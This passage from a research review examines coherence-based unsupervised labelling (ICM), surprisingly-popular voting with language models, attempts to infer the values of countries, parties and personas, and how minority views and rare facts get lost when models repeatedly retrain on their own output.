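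The researchers asked another language model to read the debates and pick the winner, but this gave worse results than keeping the majority's answer. A small statistical classifier did better, using features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and brought new arguments, along with another model's ratings of the reasoning. When it overturned the majority, it was right 81.2 percent of the time. It had learned from debates whose correct answers the researchers already knew, so this method can recover a correct minority answer only where someone has supplied correct answers for similar cases.

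### Surprisingly popular answers

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a voting rule in 2017 that can identify a correct minority answer without true labels. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. For yes-or-no questions, the rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average (*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, 2017).

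The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but suppose 80 percent of people say yes and expect 95 percent of others to agree. The 20 percent who say no know that theirs is the less common answer, and expect 80 percent to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

"Yes" gets 80 percent, less than predicted, while "no" gets 20 percent instead of the predicted 8. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it. The rule relies on the fact that people who hold a rare correct belief often know that most others disagree, while people who make a random mistake do not.

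So far the rule has not helped with language models, though they might seem well suited to it because they can learn from their corpus both what is true and what people tend to say. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried it with five models, taking 25 samples from each, on 335 questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Neither this rule nor four others, including a plain majority vote, consistently beat a single sample. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth.

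On the 35 expert questions, the surprisingly *unpopular* answer was right 80 percent of the time. But each model's majority answer was right on only 9 to 29 percent of those questions, so reversing a plain majority vote would also have scored well. An appendix reports large gains from the surprisingly popular rule on these questions, but the single-model results show at most a 5-point gain over a majority vote, which is fewer than two questions.

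In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the rule and several related ones with four models on 871 code-review questions. All the rules were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test that included TruthfulQA questions showed the same pattern. The rules gave better estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, reducing the calibration error by 21 to 32 percent, so they may help flag doubtful answers even if they can't correct them.

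*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the surprisingly popular rule gives the true answer a smaller average lead than a majority vote does. In a simulation with four voters who were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time, the rule chose correctly on 80 percent of two-option questions and the majority vote on 85 percent. The proof assumes that every voter does at least as well as chance and that voters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Popular misconceptions violate the independence assumption, so the proof has little bearing on the cases for which Prelec and colleagues designed the rule.

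Ai and colleagues had more success with a weighted vote. They looked at how the models' answers agreed across many questions and gave more weight to the models that seemed more accurate. They tested this on general-knowledge questions for which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2 percent of these and the weighted vote on 24.8 percent. The right answer can get at most two votes on such questions, so it can at best tie, and much of the gain may come from settling ties.

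The surprisingly popular rule needs some voters who know more than the rest and realise it. Repeated samples from one model don't differ in this way. The samples that answer "Harrisburg" and "Philadelphia" come from the same weights, and either could predict the vote equally well. The predictions in all three studies were also about other models' answers, not people's. None of the studies tested whether a model can find a popular misconception by comparing its prediction of people's answers with its own judgement of what is true.

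## Experiments on inferring the values of countries, parties and personas

A survey can show whether a model describes a group's values correctly, though no benchmark can show that the model itself holds the wrong values. Mahbub and colleagues used this comparison with survey answers to test ICM on questions of value. They ran ICM separately for each of 13 countries, three US political groups and four kinds of chatbot user, then checked how well the results helped a model predict each group's views.

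### From a group's name to a set of examples

The experiments turn each survey answer into a claim about a named group, for example that most Republicans would say men and women approach parenting differently. A base model uses ICM to label a set of these claims true or false. An instruction-tuned model then judges new claims about the same group, using the labelled claims as examples.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on all four datasets. "Correct labels" are the group's most common answers in the survey or, for chatbot users, the replies they preferred.

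| Dataset | Groups | Task | With ICM's labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries | Judge claims about the most common survey answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Democrats, Republicans, Independents | Judge claims about the most common survey answer | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Four kinds of user, such as people who want short, factual replies | Pick the reply the user would prefer | 78.7% | 79.2% |
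| OvertonBench | Democrats, Republicans, Independents | Write an answer that represents the group (a language model rates it out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

With no examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned model scored 63.9 percent on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5 percent on OpinionQA. Examples with random labels gave only 61.4 percent on GlobalOpinionQA, so ICM's improvement on that benchmark can't come just from showing the model the format, though some of its gains on maths may.

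ICM's labels worked about as well as the correct ones, even though many were wrong. Across the 13 countries, an average of 19 percent of ICM's labels disagreed with the survey.

Mahbub and colleagues repeated the tests with a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Llama-3.1, Qwen-3 and OLMo-3. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the 70B Llama model did as well with ICM's labels as with correct ones, and most of the others got half to two thirds of the improvement that correct labels gave. The smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of the four datasets. The method seems to need a model that has already learned a lot about the groups.

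### Coherent labels and accurate labels

To test whether coherence matters in itself, Mahbub and colleagues changed some of ICM's labels at random, keeping the set equally accurate but making it less coherent. They report that the altered labels did about eight points worse than ICM's on both surveys. Their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA show a smaller gap, 67.0 percent for the altered labels against 71.7 percent for ICM's, and no gap in one of the four parts of the data. But ICM's labels did better in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

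They conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual labels. Another explanation is that ICM's mistakes do less harm than random ones because the model already predicted them. Wen and colleagues suspected something similar when their own version of this test gave the same result. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because a label counts as coherent when the model can easily predict it.

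If the second explanation is right, the examples help the model use its existing picture of a group but can't correct that picture. In that case, when a country's most common opinion differs from the one the model predicts, the model would still assign the country the predicted opinion, and its other labels would appear to support that opinion.

### Which groups gain

The gains varied by country and party. On GlobalOpinionQA, ICM's examples raised accuracy substantially for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria or Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. On OpinionQA, they raised accuracy for Democrats and Republicans but not significantly for Independents.

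Mahbub and colleagues claim that, in general, populations underrepresented in the training text benefit least and groups with weaker baselines benefit most. These claims are in tension, since a group that appears little in the training text should tend to have a weak baseline. The paper gives exact scores with and without examples for seven groups in the other two datasets.

| Group | No examples | ICM's examples | Change | Accuracy of ICM's labels |
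|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want empathetic coaching | 85.0% | 96.7% | +11.7 | 86% |
| Users who want short, factual replies | 67.2% | 74.0% | +6.8 | 69% |
| Users who want scholarly, nuanced replies | 65.8% | 70.0% | +4.2 | 58% |
| Users who want step-by-step instructions | 78.8% | 81.3% | +2.5 | 81% |
| Republicans (out of 5) | 2.80 | 3.88 | +1.08 | 63% |
| Independents (out of 5) | 3.82 | 4.18 | +0.36 | 98% |
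| Democrats (out of 5) | 4.75 | 4.80 | +0.05 | 75% |

The claim about weak baselines holds for the political groups in this table but not for the chatbot users, among whom the group with the best baseline gained most. Democrats had little room to improve on a five-point scale, but ICM's examples closed only a fifth of the gap between the Democrats' score and 5, compared with about half for Republicans.

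The claim about underrepresented groups has even less support. Mahbub and colleagues didn't measure how much text about each group the models had read. Jordan gained but Russia didn't. The paper also lists Britain among the three countries with the lowest scores, although English-language text about Britain is plentiful.

In the two surveys, the accuracy of ICM's labels is a somewhat better guide to which groups gain. It was between 75 and 79 percent for Brazil, Nigeria, Russia and Independents, which had no significant gains, and between 86 and 90 percent for Turkey, Democrats and Republicans, which had significant gains. Jordan is an exception because it gained even though label accuracy was 79 percent, and the pattern doesn't hold in the other two datasets. Independents may be hard to label accurately because they include people close to each party, so their most common answers might not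 match any set of opinions the model has learned.

The Republican result is partly encouraging for minority views, because the instruction-tuned model could still express Republican views even though naming the party wasn't enough to bring them out. When the prompt named only the group, the model represented Democrats almost perfectly and Republicans poorly. Examples that a base model had labelled without human help closed much of that gap.

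### What one correct answer can change

For groups that the model describes badly, Mahbub and colleagues tried adding a little outside information. After a first ICM search, they found the label that was least predictable from the others under the model, replaced it with the correct answer, fixed it in place and ran the search again. They did this once in each of four parts of the data, so each country had four corrected labels, but each search used only one. The experiment simulated human input by taking the correct answers from the survey.

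The table shows accuracy on new claims after this correction and when the question is chosen in two other ways. Active learning picks the question that the model using the examples is least confident about.

| Question chosen by | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predictability in ICM | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Active learning | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| Random choice | 61% | 54% | 42% |

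Accuracy for Nigeria improved most, but the size of the gain is unclear. Mahbub and colleagues describe it as 33 percent, as more than thirty points and as a rise from a roughly even baseline, which can't all be right. Accuracy ended at 70 percent, so a gain of 33 points would mean it began at 37 percent, well below 50. If it began near 50 percent, the 33 percent must be a relative increase, from about 53 to 70 percent, or about 17 points.

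Both gains are large for so few labels. The theory of linked answers could explain them. Suppose the model has learned two sets of opinions that Nigerians might hold, and the search settles on the wrong one. A correct answer to a question on which the sets differ rules out the wrong one, and the search then relabels the other claims to match. Random choice may have done worse because it sometimes picked questions on which the sets agree, where a correct answer changes nothing. After the correction, 92 percent of ICM's labels for Nigeria were right, compared with 77 percent in the main experiment.

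Coherence fell in all three countries as accuracy rose. A fall is to be expected, because fixing a label limits what the search can choose. But it also means that the labels that were most coherent to the model described these countries less accurately than labels that were less coherent. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that maximising coherence can misrepresent a group's values. Coherence was still useful once the correct answer was in place, because in each country the method of choosing questions that gave the best accuracy on new claims also gave the highest coherence.

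These results call for caution because all the searches used one random seed, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that ICM's searches can be unstable. Mahbub and colleagues also say in one place that they reported these three countries because these had the lowest initial scores, but in another that it was because the differences were statistically significant. If they chose the countries for significance, the gains look larger than a typical country's would. In the other ten countries, the added labels made no significant difference.

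A related George Washington University thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (Pei, 2026), adds little independent evidence. Its OpinionQA scores round to the same 81.9 and 81.0 percent. Its Persona-Tailoring scores are slightly lower, at 77.4 percent with ICM's labels and 78.0 percent with correct ones. It also tests a procedure called Human-Guided Correction on OpinionQA and concludes only that the procedure may support limited revisions afterwards. That test used a different part of the data, so its results aren't comparable with the main scores.

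### Minorities inside a group

All the survey scores treat the group's most common answer as the correct one. If 55 percent of Brazilians support a policy and 45 percent oppose it, a method that always answers "support" gets a perfect score without showing that nearly half the country disagrees. On questions with three options, less than half the group may have chosen the most common answer.

The most common answers to each question, taken together, might describe nobody. Suppose three equally large blocs in a country answer three yes-or-no questions. The first bloc answers yes, yes, no, the second yes, no, yes, and the third no, yes, yes. Two thirds of the country answers "yes" to each question, but no one answers "yes" to all three. Scoring against the most common answers could therefore penalize a method for finding a set of views that people do hold together.

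The paper says it also compares predicted and actual distributions of opinion within each group, which would show whether the model captures disagreement, but the figure it cites for this shows accuracy instead.

Researchers could give the model a more relevant target by naming a narrower group, such as young Republicans, much as a volume-based target did for small hospitals. But every narrower group has its own minority, and the model will usually have read less about it. Mahbub and colleagues leave modelling individual people to future work.

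Naming the group also turns a question of value into a question of fact. A model's answer to whether women should have equal rights is part of its default view, but whether most Brazilians think they should is a fact about Brazilians. These experiments test whether a model can describe a view on request, not what it answers by default. Because they leave the weights unchanged, they also can't show whether training on coherent labels would alter those default answers.

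### Preferences that the prompt leaves out

When the prompt doesn't specify whose preference to apply, ICM has to rely on what the model already associates with the question. This is why it failed when Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. They designed the task to be impossible, and a person given the same instructions would have failed too. They describe such a preference as not "salient" to the model, because the model doesn't associate good poems with the sun.

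Naming the community in the prompt may help for a minority with an unusual standard, if the model has read enough about that community. If it has read little, the search will still return a full set of labels, probably based on better-known groups. The coherence score would not distinguish these labels from a real description of the community.

Labels can also track a more noticeable feature instead of the one the prompt asks for. Canavan and colleagues asked for labels showing whether comments on a news site were sexually explicit. With most methods, the labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. The exception was their stand-in for ICM, so it isn't clear that ICM would make this mistake. But the stand-in did confuse accuracy with political leaning in their test on political statements.

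### Fine-tuning on ICM's moral judgements

Developers who use ICM to train an assistant would normally change its weights, and wouldn't name a group whose values it should infer. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) come closer to this case in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They had four base models use ICM to label moral claims, such as the claim that it's polite to quit a job without notice, and then fine-tuned the models on the labels.

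On Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced judgements about everyday behaviour, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd at least 81 percent of the time for every model, and fine-tuning on them did about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. Here too, the crowd's judgement counted as the right answer. The second benchmark, ETHICS, excludes ambiguous cases and keeps those on which, for example, four of five raters agreed. High accuracy on such questions shows that ICM finds the majority's judgement when the majority is large, but it can't show what happens to minority judgements.

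In one test by Alizadeh and colleagues, ICM's preference for consistency helped minorities. The test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as refugees, Muslims and tall people, and checked whether the models affirmed each right for everyone. Base models failed on 12.0 percent of the statements, chat models on 9.9 percent and ICM on 4.1 percent. The prejudiced answers were the rare ones, and ICM probably reduced them because denying a right to one group is inconsistent with affirming it for almost every other group. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

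Alizadeh and colleagues also used ICM's labels to build a reward model. The assistant they trained with it won 71.7 percent of comparisons against one trained with a reward model based on human labels. They don't report how either assistant answered contested questions before and after training.

### The missing test of default values

No published study appears to have measured a model's default values before and after training for coherence. Wen and colleagues trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with ICM's labels and one with human labels, and scored the quality of their responses with a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. An ordinary opinion survey of both assistants would have shown whether their default values differed.

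De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) ran the closest experiment to the missing one in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on its own judgements of moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had the model argue each from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged better.

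The model became more consistent on ambiguous dilemmas from another benchmark. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6 percent of the time, down from 14.3 percent. Other measures stayed about the same or got worse. The model sided with the person telling the story 44.0 percent of the time, about as often as before (45.3 percent). It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5 percent, up from 5.2) and picked the right moral for a fable less often (53.4 percent, down from 56.5).

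The writing shifted in much the same way under all five ethical theories, toward firm verdicts with many more uses of "must" and "should". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues interpret this as a change of style that doesn't commit the model to any particular theory. But they didn't measure whether training changed which sides the model took on contested questions. It could have kept favouring the same sides or dropped the less common ones.

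*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) made measurements relevant to this question, but its training signal came from ordinary post-training rather than self-training for coherence. The experiment used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained copies of three models to prefer one side. Throughout training, they tested the models on questions that weren't in the training data. One test used neutral wording. Another used prompts that told the model to follow the principle behind one side, then the principle behind the other.

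With ordinary fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every neutral question. They also became less able to follow the other side on request as training continued. Near the end, Llama-3.1 could hardly do so on multiple-choice questions and could no longer recognise which option matched the other side's principle. The loss came later in free text, so some versions could still argue for a side whose option they would no longer pick.

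This result matters for coherence training because a very coherent set of labels can be one-sided. If opinions come in two packages, every answer in the most coherent set comes from the same package. The theory of sharpening treats each prompt separately and predicts that a model keeps or strengthens a minority view when someone asks for it. But Dierking and colleagues show that training on one kind of prompt can damage the answers to another. A small amount of training on recognising which answer fits which principle reversed the loss. Llama-3.1 could then follow both sides on more than 90 percent of questions, and its default stayed mostly the same.

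Their measurements could be combined with ICM in five steps:

1. Choose several hundred contested questions with known survey results, and keep some topics out of the training data. Include minorities whose members agree on many questions, as well as minority opinions unrelated to any other question.
2. Record the base model's default answers in neutral wording, their spread over repeated samples, and its ability to recognise and argue for each side on request.
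3. Run ICM on the training questions without naming any group.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on ICM's labels. Fine-tune other copies on randomly altered labels, on the model's own first guesses, and on ICM's labels for maths problems.
5. Repeat the measurements during training, including on the topics left out. Run the whole procedure with several random seeds.

The comparison copies would help separate possible causes. Training on altered labels that agree with the survey majority as often as ICM's do would show whether coherence has an effect beyond that agreement. Training on first guesses would show whether the search for coherence changes the outcome more than reinforcing the prior does. Training on maths would show whether values can shift through shared weights, without any training on the values themselves.

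The model should have a public training corpus, like those that Ceron and colleagues studied, so that researchers can estimate how common each position was in the text. The majority view in a country may be a minority view in the corpus, in which case self-training could move the model away from what most people in that country think.

If the theory is right, default answers should move toward the largest set of linked opinions, and isolated minority opinions should disappear before those of a close-knit minority. The theory is less clear about whether the model could still express, on request, the views that disappear from its default answers. If each prompt is treated separately, it should be able to, but the results of Dierking and colleagues suggest that this ability might fade if training continued long enough.

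## Experiments over many rounds of training on a model's own output

The survey experiments applied ICM without updating the model. A developer could instead train a model on its own labels, relabel the questions with the new model and train again. A shift too small to notice in one round could then add up. In the largest body of research on repeated training, each model trains on text from the previous model rather than on labels, usually without any selection for coherence. Rare words and facts disappear in these experiments even when nothing selects against them.

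### Why rare items disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match the ten rolls. The new die can never land on 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss any given number about 16 percent of the time.

An item with probability π is missing from a sample of n with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. For a 1 percent item and a sample of 100, that is about 37 percent. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include the 1 percent item, but it would miss a 0.1 percent item about 37 percent of the time.

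If each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sample, an item missing from that sample has zero probability in the new model and can return only from outside data. With samples of 100, an item that starts at 1 percent is gone after two rounds in about 53 percent of runs, and after ten rounds in about 84 percent.

An item that starts at 1 percent can double its share by happening to turn up twice in the sample, but the process favors neither increases nor decreases, so the item's average share over many runs stays at 1 percent. In the long run, it disappears in 99 percent of runs and replaces everything else in the other 1 percent. Geneticists call this neutral drift. A minority view usually disappears under drift because it starts with few copies.

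Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested whether drift explains what happens when language models train on their own output. The simplest model only counts sequences of up to three words. Le trained it on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then on its own text for 12 rounds. By the end, the number of different rare words in the training text had fallen to 20 percent of its starting value, which matched a prediction based on word frequencies alone. When new human text made up 30 percent of each round's training data, the number fell only to 75 percent.

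Le fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained model with 125 million parameters, on its own text for ten rounds, starting again from the pretrained weights each time. The text kept 59 percent of its rare words, more than the 33 percent expected from drift, probably because the pretrained weights still encoded the missing words and the model produced them again in every round.

To test this, Le used research abstracts written after OPT's pretraining, with 30 percent human text in each round. In late rounds, models that restarted from the pretrained weights gave rare words about 62 percent of the probability that a model trained only on human text did. Models that continued from the previous round's weights gave them about 44 percent, and this was still falling. If the same holds for self-training on labels, a developer who fine-tunes the original base model in each round should lose less than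 one who keeps updating the same weights, as majority-vote training does.

### Model collapse and the reply

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, *Nature*, 2024). *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which reanalyses their published figures, describes five runs of ten generations, keeping either none or 10 percent of the original data.

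The preprint distinguished early model collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which it blends different kinds of material and its output no longer resembles the original data. The measured damage was milder than "collapse" suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the error on human text in the preprint rose at first and then levelled off 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. In Le's harsher version, no human text entered even through the prompts, and perplexity on human text more than doubled, from 47 to 102.

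In both experiments, the harshest condition discarded all the human text after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that this is unrealistic, because generated text joins the human text on the web rather than replacing it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model's output either replaced the previous data or was added to all the earlier data. Error on the original kind of story rose round after round when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

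Accumulation also gives each model more data to train on. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with an equally large amount of newly generated text. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data must also have mattered.

They explain the difference with a simple linear model. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, say one unit, so ten rounds add ten units. Under accumulation, round i adds at most about 1/i² units, because each round's new data make up a smaller share of the total. Ten rounds add at most about 1.55 units, and the sum never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are.

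Limiting average error doesn't preserve every rare feature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories, even though the original photographs, including those with glasses, stayed in the training data throughout.

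### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error didn't keep growing.

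In 2026, researchers still disagreed about when training on synthetic data causes model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model that synthetic data need not cause collapse, and that the outcome depends on whether a model's sources are stable. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios easy to avoid with normal data practices, but see the loss of rare data as a real threat that could fall hardest on marginalised groups. For minority views, the definition of collapse that matters is this loss of rare data, which can happen while a model's average error hardly changes.

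Adding human text may also slow a drift without changing its direction. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, trained eight small models for five rounds on a shared pool of one another's text. When all the models contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. In a pool dominated by one model, replacing a quarter of the text with human writing left the models about 0.7 rounds behind where they would have been without it by round five, and replacing half left them about 1.7 rounds behind. They still drifted in nearly the same direction. Liu and Han ran the versions with human text only once, and they measured style, so we can't infer that opinions would drift in the same way.

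### Recycling everything and recycling a selection

Coherence-based self-training uses only a selected part of a model's output, and Le's experiments show how much selection can matter. In some runs, Le's models generated twice as much text as they needed and trained on half of it. The table gives the share of rare words left at the end.

| Text kept for training | Word-counting model, 12 rounds | OPT-125m, 10 rounds |
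|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 59% |
| A random half | 20% | 57% |
| The half the model found most probable | 24% | 5% |

Choosing the most probable text damaged OPT-125m far more than recycling text without a filter. It also made the model's writing much less varied, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per thousand words, compared with 940 when a random half of the text was kept. The filter made little difference to the word-counting model, whose probabilities differ less between whole passages. Le also tried favouring text with rare words. This preserved 56 percent of those words in the word-counting model but made it worse at predicting human text than using no filter did, because the errors around the rare words were kept too.

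A simple calculation shows why selection compounds so quickly. Suppose a minority answer starts at 10 percent, and each round of sharpening squares the probabilities of all answers and rescales them to sum to 1. In the last row, 30 percent of each round's training data comes from the original distribution.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, average over many runs | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
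| Squaring | 10% | 1.2% | 0.000002% | almost 0% |
| Squaring, with 30% original answers | 10% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Outside data keep the answer from disappearing but don't restore its original share, so the accumulation results apply only in part. They suggest that a regular supply of original answers would keep a minority view above some minimum share, much as Qiu, Ismail and colleagues did by mixing the initial context into their sampler. They don't show that the view would keep its original share if every round selected against it.

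The sampling argument also applies, in modified form, to majority-vote training. An answer that the model gives 1 percent of the time is missing from a batch of 64 solutions about 53 percent of the time. When it is missing, the vote neither rewards nor penalises it directly. When it appears, it almost always loses the vote and is penalised. ICM labels a fixed list of claims, so no claim can drop out by chance, but the search can give a claim the wrong label.

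Le's filter is closer to Huang, Block and colleagues' sharpening than to ICM. Because Le's filter judged each passage separately, a rare claim with many links to other claims might do better under a coherence filter than it did here.

### Rare truths that are new

A correct belief may be rare because it is new, as the bacterial theory of ulcers was in the 1980s. Le tested a similar case with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. Some of them moved between rounds. In every round, OPT-125m was trained on 30 percent human text, which gave the current addresses, and 70 percent text written by its previous version. The table shows how often the model named the right city, averaged over rounds 6 to 10.

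| Share of people who moved each round | Restarting from pretrained weights | Continuing from the last weights | Trained on human text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 65% | 55% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 12% | 28% | 53% |

Continuing from the previous round's weights clearly helped as long as nobody moved, because the model kept adding to what it had already learned. The pretrained weights did not help, since the people were invented. When 40 percent of people moved in each round, the same model named a former city for 21 percent of them. With human text only, outdated answers never exceeded 3 percent.

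Self-training without outside data is a more extreme case, since none of the text would mention a move.

### Minority groups over five rounds

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured how repeated training on a model's own output affects people who are unusual in their occupation. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions, then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds. After each round, they tested whether the model could pick the profession of the person in a real biography over a similar one, such as nurse or physician. They compared accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the 28 differences into a single measure of the gap.

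| | Gap after human text | Largest gap | Gap after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing weights, model completes real openings | 13.2 points | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuing weights, model writes whole biographies | 13.2 points | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Restarting each round, model completes real openings | 13.2 points | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarting each round, model writes whole biographies | 13.2 points | 19.7 | 18.9 |
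| Human text in every round | 13.2 points | 13.2 | 12.6 |

In the first condition, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses before it trained on its own text, and 43 points less often by the end. The disadvantage for female professors grew from 22 points to 31. These are errors about real people who don't fit the usual pattern, much like the errors about small hospitals.

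The apparent recovery in the second row is probably not real. The model's errors may have become more equal because it was getting worse at everything. By the fifth round, it scored 24.6 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round supports this, since the bias gap widened by 3 to 4 points in all four synthetic conditions while MMLU fell by less than 2. In later rounds, both got worse together. The gap also fluctuated from round to round, and the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so the figures for individual professions are uncertain. Over the five rounds, each model became better at predicting its own training text, so that measure didn't reveal either problem.

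### When people learn from the model as well

None of these experiments tracked opinions, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) did, in a wider loop that includes users. Models learn from what people write, people adopt some of what they read in the models' output, and the next models learn from what those people write. The hypothesis is that this loop eventually fixes a population on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift.

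Their mathematical version has one model and N − 1 people who are all estimating the same unknown number. Everyone makes new, noisy measurements in every round. The model combines what people believe and reports the result, and people treat its report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, then again in the next round. If λ₁ is how much weight the model gives each person's belief and λ₂ how much weight people give the model's, the outcome depends on

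(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

The group finds the truth if the product is 1 or less. Above 1, confidence grows faster than evidence comes in, and the group settles on a wrong value. With 100 people, weights of 0.2 each give a product of 4, and weights of 0.05 give 0.25. Raising β in coherence sampling likewise counts the same evidence more than once.

Qiu, He and colleagues also used 100 copies of a small language model to simulate people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model summarised all the opinions, and the simulated people read the summary and revised their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On the topic for which the paper shows the full distribution, opinions formed two camps at the start and one after 200 rounds.

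This shows how a minority view could disappear without any training, since no weights changed. It is weak evidence about people, because the prompts told the copies how much to trust the summary and the copies never received new facts. The convergence may partly reflect how one language model responds to being told what an authority thinks.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Researchers analysed about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured the variety of users' concepts, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers tracked the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

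They call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The measure is also limited because it records which concepts people mention, not which side they take. Users could all write about abortion and disagree as much as ever, or write about many subjects from a single point of view.

Le adds an economic reason to expect trouble. In a mathematical model where people can either find an answer themselves at a cost or ask an AI for free, they stop finding answers themselves until the AI is no more useful than doing the work. If finding an answer costs 30 percent of the value of a right one, the AI's accuracy settles at 70 percent. Checking helps when its cost is low, and at a cost of 5 percent it raises the average benefit to people from 0.70 to 0.93. Nobody has tested this with real users. If it is right, the people most likely to discover a rare truth are also the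 ones tempted to stop looking when a convenient AI is available.

### A society of artificial authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, ran an early experiment that is much closer to coherence-based self-training. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some of 200 objects, which can be thought of as tennis players ordered by height, and wrote short texts in an artificial language about who was taller than whom. No author contradicted themselves. For each society, the researchers trained a small language model from scratch on 100,000 of these texts.

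The model's confidence in a statement roughly matched the share of authors who believed it, counting each author with no view as half a vote. If 3 of 15 authors disagreed with the rest, the model's confidence in their view was about 20 percent. The match was good when most authors had expressed a view on the statement and much worse when few had.

Consistent authors can add up to an inconsistent model. Take three authors and three players:

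| | Tallest | Middle | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Ana | Bea | Cleo |
| Author 2 | Bea | Cleo | Ana |
| Author 3 | Cleo | Ana | Bea |

Two of the three authors think Ana is taller than Bea, two think Bea is taller than Cleo, and two think Cleo is taller than Ana. A model that follows the majority on each pair treats all three statements as true, but they can't all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. In the worst cases, the trained models broke about one in five logical constraints of this kind.

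Betz and Richardson then trained each model on its own output for 600 steps. Each step went as follows:

1. The model picked 200 statements it strongly believed and wrote five continuations of each.
2. A program kept the texts that the model scored in its top 15 percent and that contained at least six well-formed sentences.
3. The program hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in each sentence, and the model trained on filling it in.

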